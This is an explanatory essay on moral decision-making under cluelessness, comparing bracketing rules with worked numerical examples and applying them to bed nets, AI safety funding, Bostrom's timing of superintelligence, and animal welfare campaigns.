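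Thornley's and Vinding's rules give different verdicts once a constraint against harm is added. If 10 is subtracted from each project for the unforeseeable harm it does, as in the example of the drive to the supermarket, the programme's value runs from −109 to +92.5 with long-run effects included. The programme is still the best option on some function, so Thornley's rule permits it, and the funder still avoids paralysis because of its cluelessness. Under Vinding's formula, the midpoint is −8.25 and saving is better to degree 0.08. This preference is weak, but nearly five times as strong as the preference for the programme on the impartial view.

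## Setting aside the effects that cannot be compared

Thornley's and Vinding's rules still count every long-run effect, so a range from −100 to +100 outweighs whatever else the funder knows. The funder could instead leave out the effects it can't compare and decide on the rest. Many donors already do this when they buy bed nets without considering the effects on the population in 2300. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this approach as a rule called bracketing, for people who care about everyone equally. DiGiovanni's method for setting aside whole moral views is an offshoot of the same idea.

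### Nets, wishes and people not yet born

The paper assigns numbers to Mogensen's choice between funding bed nets and granting a sick child's wish. It treats future people as a single beneficiary, who does well unless the world runs out of resources.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
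| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources have a 0.3 chance of running out if the donor pays for the wish. If the donor buys nets, the population changes and the chance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (The paper's range starts at 0.3, but then the nets could never be better for future people, and the donor would know which option they should prefer.) The wish has an expected value of 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6, while the nets' expected value could be anything from −60 to +30, so neither option is better under maximality.

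For future people alone, the difference between the nets and the wish ranges from −75 to +15, so neither option is clearly better for them. Bracketing therefore sets the effects on future people aside, and on the remaining effects the nets are better by 10 − 1 = 9.

A donor who brackets accepts that the difference in total could be anything from −66 to +24. This differs from claiming that the effects on future people cancel out, in which case the nets would have a higher expected total, by 9. DiGiovanni's objection that a new discovery would upset the balance doesn't apply, because bracketing doesn't require the effects to balance. It relies on the moral claim that effects favouring neither option shouldn't override a clear reason to save a child.

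Bracketing also has no cut-off date. Whether an effect counts depends on whether its direction is clear, so we might count an effect a thousand years away and set aside one next week.

DiGiovanni doubts that the remaining reason is as urgent as it would be if everything else were equal. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second place in the EA Forum's competition, replies with a case of ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that saving a life will also lead to either an enormous benefit or an enormous harm, each with a probability of exactly one half. People who follow expected value save the life without hesitation, although one of the two will certainly happen. This is a fair reply to anyone troubled by uncertainty as such. But a donor who brackets cannot argue, as one can in the fifty-fifty case, that the chosen action has the better expected total.

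### Three people on whom the versions disagree

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. In the bottom-up version, the donor compares the options for each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest.

In top-down bracketing, the donor compares the options' effects on groups. A group qualifies if the options' total effects on it can be clearly compared, and it is maximal if no larger qualifying group contains it. One option beats another if it is at least as good for every maximal group and better for at least one. In the donation example, the only maximal group is the two children, so both versions favour the nets.

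The versions disagree in a case with three people, two options and an event that could have any probability from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off under A. If the event has probability p, person 2 expects 10p under A and 20(1 − p) under B, so A is better for them only when p is above 2/3. For person 3, A is better only when p is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out persons 2 and 3 and chooses A because person 1 gains one unit. But B has the higher total, 20 to 11, whether or not the event happens. Top-down bracketing chooses B because the comparison is clear for all three people together.

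Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because they don't want a consequentialist to choose an option that is certain to have the lower total. But this version also has an odd result. Suppose a fourth person has the same stake as person 1. One committee uses top-down bracketing for persons 1 and 2, and another uses it for persons 3 and 4. Both choose A, but a single committee acting for all four would choose B, by 20 to 12.

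Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose person 1 gets two units from A, one from B and none from C. Person 2 gets 2 from A, 20 from B and 10 from C if the event happens, and 10, 2 and 20 if it doesn't. Nobody can say whether A or B is better for person 2, or whether B or C is, so person 1's gains decide both comparisons, and A beats B and B beats C. But C beats A, because it gives person 2 8 or 10 more units, which outweighs person 1's loss of two. To stop anyone exploiting the circle, Kollin and colleagues first rule out plans that are worse than another workable plan in total expected value, and bracket only among the rest. They concede that this may give poor advice about when to gather information, because new information can change whom the donor sets aside.

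### Choosing the groups

The donor in the first example treated the saved child as one effect and everything in the far future as another. DiGiovanni objected in 2025 that someone could divide the effects differently. They could say that the nets raise the risk of extinction in one particular way, which clearly makes one possible world with an astronomical number of happy people less likely, and that all the other effects are unclear. The same reasoning would then count against the nets.

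Top-down bracketing prevents the donor from picking a convenient group, because the verdict has to be the same for every maximal group, but often it isn't. Clifton (2025), in a less formal essay also called *Bracketing Cluelessness*, gives the example of a campaign to reduce meat-eating. The campaign spares farmed animals, but it also frees land for wild animals, whose lives may be miserable. Suppose it is worth +100 to farmed animals and anything from −20 to −300 to wild ones, so the total runs from −200 to +80. The campaign is good for a group built up from the farmed animals and bad for one built up from the wild animals, so bracketing gives no verdict. The bottom-up version doesn't help, because the effect on each kind of animal has a clear direction and only the sum is unclear.

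The same conflict arises on a much larger scale when we consider future people. Almost any choice changes who is born, so one group could contain all the happy people who will exist only if the donor buys nets, and another could contain all those who will exist only if the donor pays for the wish.

Clifton suggests comparing regions of space and time instead of people. A street in the year 2500 might contain one happy stranger if the donor buys nets and a different one if the donor doesn't. Nobody can say which is more likely, so the donor leaves the street out of the comparison. This gives donors more guidance, but Clifton admits that regions, unlike people, don't seem to matter morally.

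### Deciding person by person

*Impartial Partially* defends the bottom-up version and applies it to whole persons. In the three-person case, person 1 could complain if the donor chose B. Persons 2 and 3 have a lot at stake, but given what the donor knows, neither has grounds to prefer one option over the other. The essay argues that if only one person has a complaint, an altruist should act on it, even if the total is lower as a result.

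The essay supports this with an example from Shelly Kagan, in which an endless line of people has exactly one person at each whole-number level of welfare, including negative levels. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at each level, so anyone who looked only at the list of levels would see no improvement, although every person has gained. This is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but a weaker reason to choose A in the three-person case, because nobody in Kagan's line loses anything, while persons 2 and 3 are certain to lose 10 units between them.

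*Impartial Partially* answers the grouping objection by pointing out that persons are separate units before anyone asks which option they favour. The donor considers everything that might happen to a person over their whole life and cannot separate the near effects from the distant ones.

Mogensen, one of the judges, wasn't convinced that this settles who the persons are. We can call whoever would get 20 units under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is person 3 if the event happens and person 2 if it doesn't, and gets nothing under A in either case. The other of persons 2 and 3 gets 10 under A and nothing under B. All three comparisons are now clear, and bottom-up bracketing chooses B, by 20 to 11. A donor can identify people in the far future only by descriptions, such as "whoever lives in this house in 2200", which is a possible reply to anyone who objects that "Twiggy" is only a description.

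The other two judges, Clifton and DiGiovanni, raised the problem of people who may never exist. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the donor chooses A and won't exist otherwise. If not existing counts as a welfare of 0, then A is clearly better for Alice, so she stays in the comparison. Vast numbers of other possible people also stay in, some better off under A and some under B, and nobody can say which side has more at stake. The donor could instead match Alice with a counterpart who would exist only under B, and set both aside if it is unclear which of them would do better. But treating one person as a stand-in for another fits badly with a theory based on concern for individuals.

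St. Jules thought counterparts might still be defensible. People stay the same person over time partly because their DNA keeps producing similar psychological traits, and relatives share some of that DNA through common ancestors. Being the same person might then be a matter of degree, and any two humans would be closer counterparts than a human and a chicken.

Impartial Partially rejected counterparts and doubted that people who don't exist have a welfare of 0. On the author's view, Alice is left out of the comparison if her life might be either happy or miserable. If it would certainly be miserable, she counts against A, though nobody can say exactly how strongly. If A would also save Mel from malaria, the donor can't weigh Mel's rescue against Alice's misery and may choose either option. The author thinks this is the right answer, since a theory should give no verdict where the reasons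 don't support one. DiGiovanni agreed with the general point but said it undercuts the essay's claim that bracketing preserves guidance for altruists. Bed nets presumably help some far-future people and harm others, so even the example that motivated bracketing might yield no verdict.

Another commenter imagined an act that gives the person acting a tasty snack, leaves buried glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and has large, unclear effects on the far future. Those unclear effects might compensate the injured person, so that person is set aside and the act is judged by the snack alone. Impartial Partially doubted that anyone would be clueless about the injury, and added that other moral rules forbid leaving the glass. Buhler wondered whether the snack's effect on the eater's *whole life* was any clearer. If it isn't, the eater is set aside too and there is no verdict.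 DiGiovanni would rather compare moments of experience than whole persons. The snack would then count, but so would the moments of pain and pleasure in the far future.

### AI safety for people now alive

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes, because people usually know less about how their actions affect the distant future. They apply the same reasoning to attempts to prevent a bad lock-in, since these could backfire.

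Much of the case for AI safety doesn't depend on the distant future, though. A commenter on Clifton's essay pointed out that many people who worry about AI think it may soon kill the children whom the nets protect. If an alignment programme reduced the risk of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If it cost the funder's ten million dollars, that would be $1,250 per life. At GiveWell's 2018 estimates, the same money spent on nets would do as much good as preventing between about 3,100 and 13,200 children's deaths. So the programme could compete with a very good charity even without counting future generations.

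However, nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and the calculation assumes that it is positive. Someone who replied to the commenter demanded evidence that a concrete intervention reduces AI risk in expectation, and that it does more for the people who remain in the comparison than the best alternatives, such as animal welfare work.

Suppose the funder thinks the programme could change the risk by one in a million in either direction. The expected result could be anything from 8,000 lives saved to 8,000 lost. It is just as unclear whether the programme would help or harm any particular living person, so bottom-up bracketing removes nearly everyone. A child who would otherwise catch malaria stays in the comparison between buying nets and saving the money, because a net reduces that child's risk of death by far more than one in a million.

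The researchers whom the alignment programme would employ are the people most likely to stay in the comparison. Their salaries clearly benefit them, and a one-in-a-million risk is too small to outweigh that benefit. Bracketing may therefore favour the programme over saving the money, but only because it pays these salaries, which is not why anyone wants to fund it.

The result would change completely if better evidence showed that the programme reduces the risk by between 0.1 and 1.9 in a million. All eight billion people would then count, and the programme would save between 800 and 15,200 lives in expectation.

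### Those who would lose from a delay

The sum also leaves out people who would die while waiting for medical treatments that AI might invent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, so 8,000 deaths occur roughly every 68 minutes. If superintelligence would quickly prevent nearly all such deaths, a safety project that delayed it by more than 68 minutes would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A one-year pause would lead to about 62 million deaths, and would have to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many.

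Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. An average person has about 40 years left. Superintelligence might lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years from an immediate launch, compared with 40 if it is never launched. The immediate launch gives them more years whenever x is below 97%.

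That figure compares an immediate launch only with no launch, and treats every extra year as equally valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. The more useful calculation allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, and in it the benefit of a delay depends on how quickly they succeed. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 20%.

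| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Effect of a one-year delay on average life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of its current level | 2.6 years | about +110 years |
| 10% | 8 months | about +0.6 years |
| 1% | none | about −24 years |

A funder who considers all three rates reasonable can't say whether a one-year pause is good or bad, even if the funder counts only the effects on people now alive.

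A delay also affects people differently, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. Suppose a three-year pause would change the risk from 20% to between 15% and 21%. An old person has a 30% chance of dying during the pause, and a young person 0.3%. Without the pause, each has an 80% chance of living to benefit from the new medicine. With the pause, the old person's chance is between 55% and 60%, and the young person's is between 79% and 85%.

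The pause is clearly worse for the old person and unclear for the young one. If those chances are all that matters, bottom-up bracketing sets aside the young and rejects the pause because it is worse for the old. Top-down bracketing also rejects it, even if there are ten young people for every old one, because every maximal group contains too many old people to favour the pause. But if the pause would reduce the risk to between 15% and 19%, it is clearly better for the young, and neither version gives a verdict. These figures are invented, but they show that under bracketing, concern for living people doesn't reliably support AI safety.

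Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explicitly draws no policy conclusion and lists many ways a pause could backfire. Its closest thing to a recommendation is to move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers can study the actual system. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote its calculation as support for going faster, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defended studying the interests of living people separately, as one part of a fuller moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

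### When near-term effects are unclear too

Animal welfare campaigns avoid most of these complications because they aim at results within a few years, and campaigners can often check what happened. But in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that it is still unclear whether many of these campaigns do more good than harm.

One example is a reform that makes chickens' lives better but chicken meat more expensive. By rough guesses, it might prevent 5% to 30% of the affected chickens' suffering. Some customers would switch to fish and shrimp, which are much smaller, and this might add suffering equal to 0.5% to 25% of what the chickens endured before the reform. Total suffering could therefore fall by as much as 29.5% of that amount (30 − 0.5) or rise by as much as 20% (25 − 5). Better studies of what customers buy instead might narrow this range,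 which is harder to do for questions about the far future.

A campaign can also harm the animals it is meant to help. Electrical stunning is supposed to spare fish a painful death, but it could cause them more pain if slaughterhouses often botch it.

Past results don't always help either, because it may be unclear which ones are relevant. DiGiovanni imagines advocates considering an aggressive tactic on behalf of insects. In all earlier animal campaigns, the tactic worked 15% of the time and backfired 5% of the time. In the few campaigns for small animals, it worked 5% of the time and backfired 10% of the time. The small-animal campaigns are more like the insect campaign, but there are too few to give reliable rates. People who campaign for an AI pause have the same difficulty when they look for lessons in earlier campaigns about nuclear weapons or climate change.

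DiGiovanni proposes a test much like robustness screening, but limited to the effects that count, with some allowance for undiscovered ones. Good signs are a short, simple route to the benefit and results that people can observe in time to stop if things go wrong. DiGiovanni tentatively favours more humane slaughter of farmed invertebrates, such as faster ways of killing insects. If this raised prices, customers would probably switch to larger animals, so fewer animals would die for each meal. It might still be unclear whether that is an improvement if nobody can compare an insect's suffering with a chicken's.

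Some AI work affects people through only a few steps, and its results can be observed. An engineer who corrects a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses can count the dangerous recommendations before and after the correction. Nobody can count extinctions that way, so the funder can't check whether its programme saved or lost 8,000 lives in expectation.
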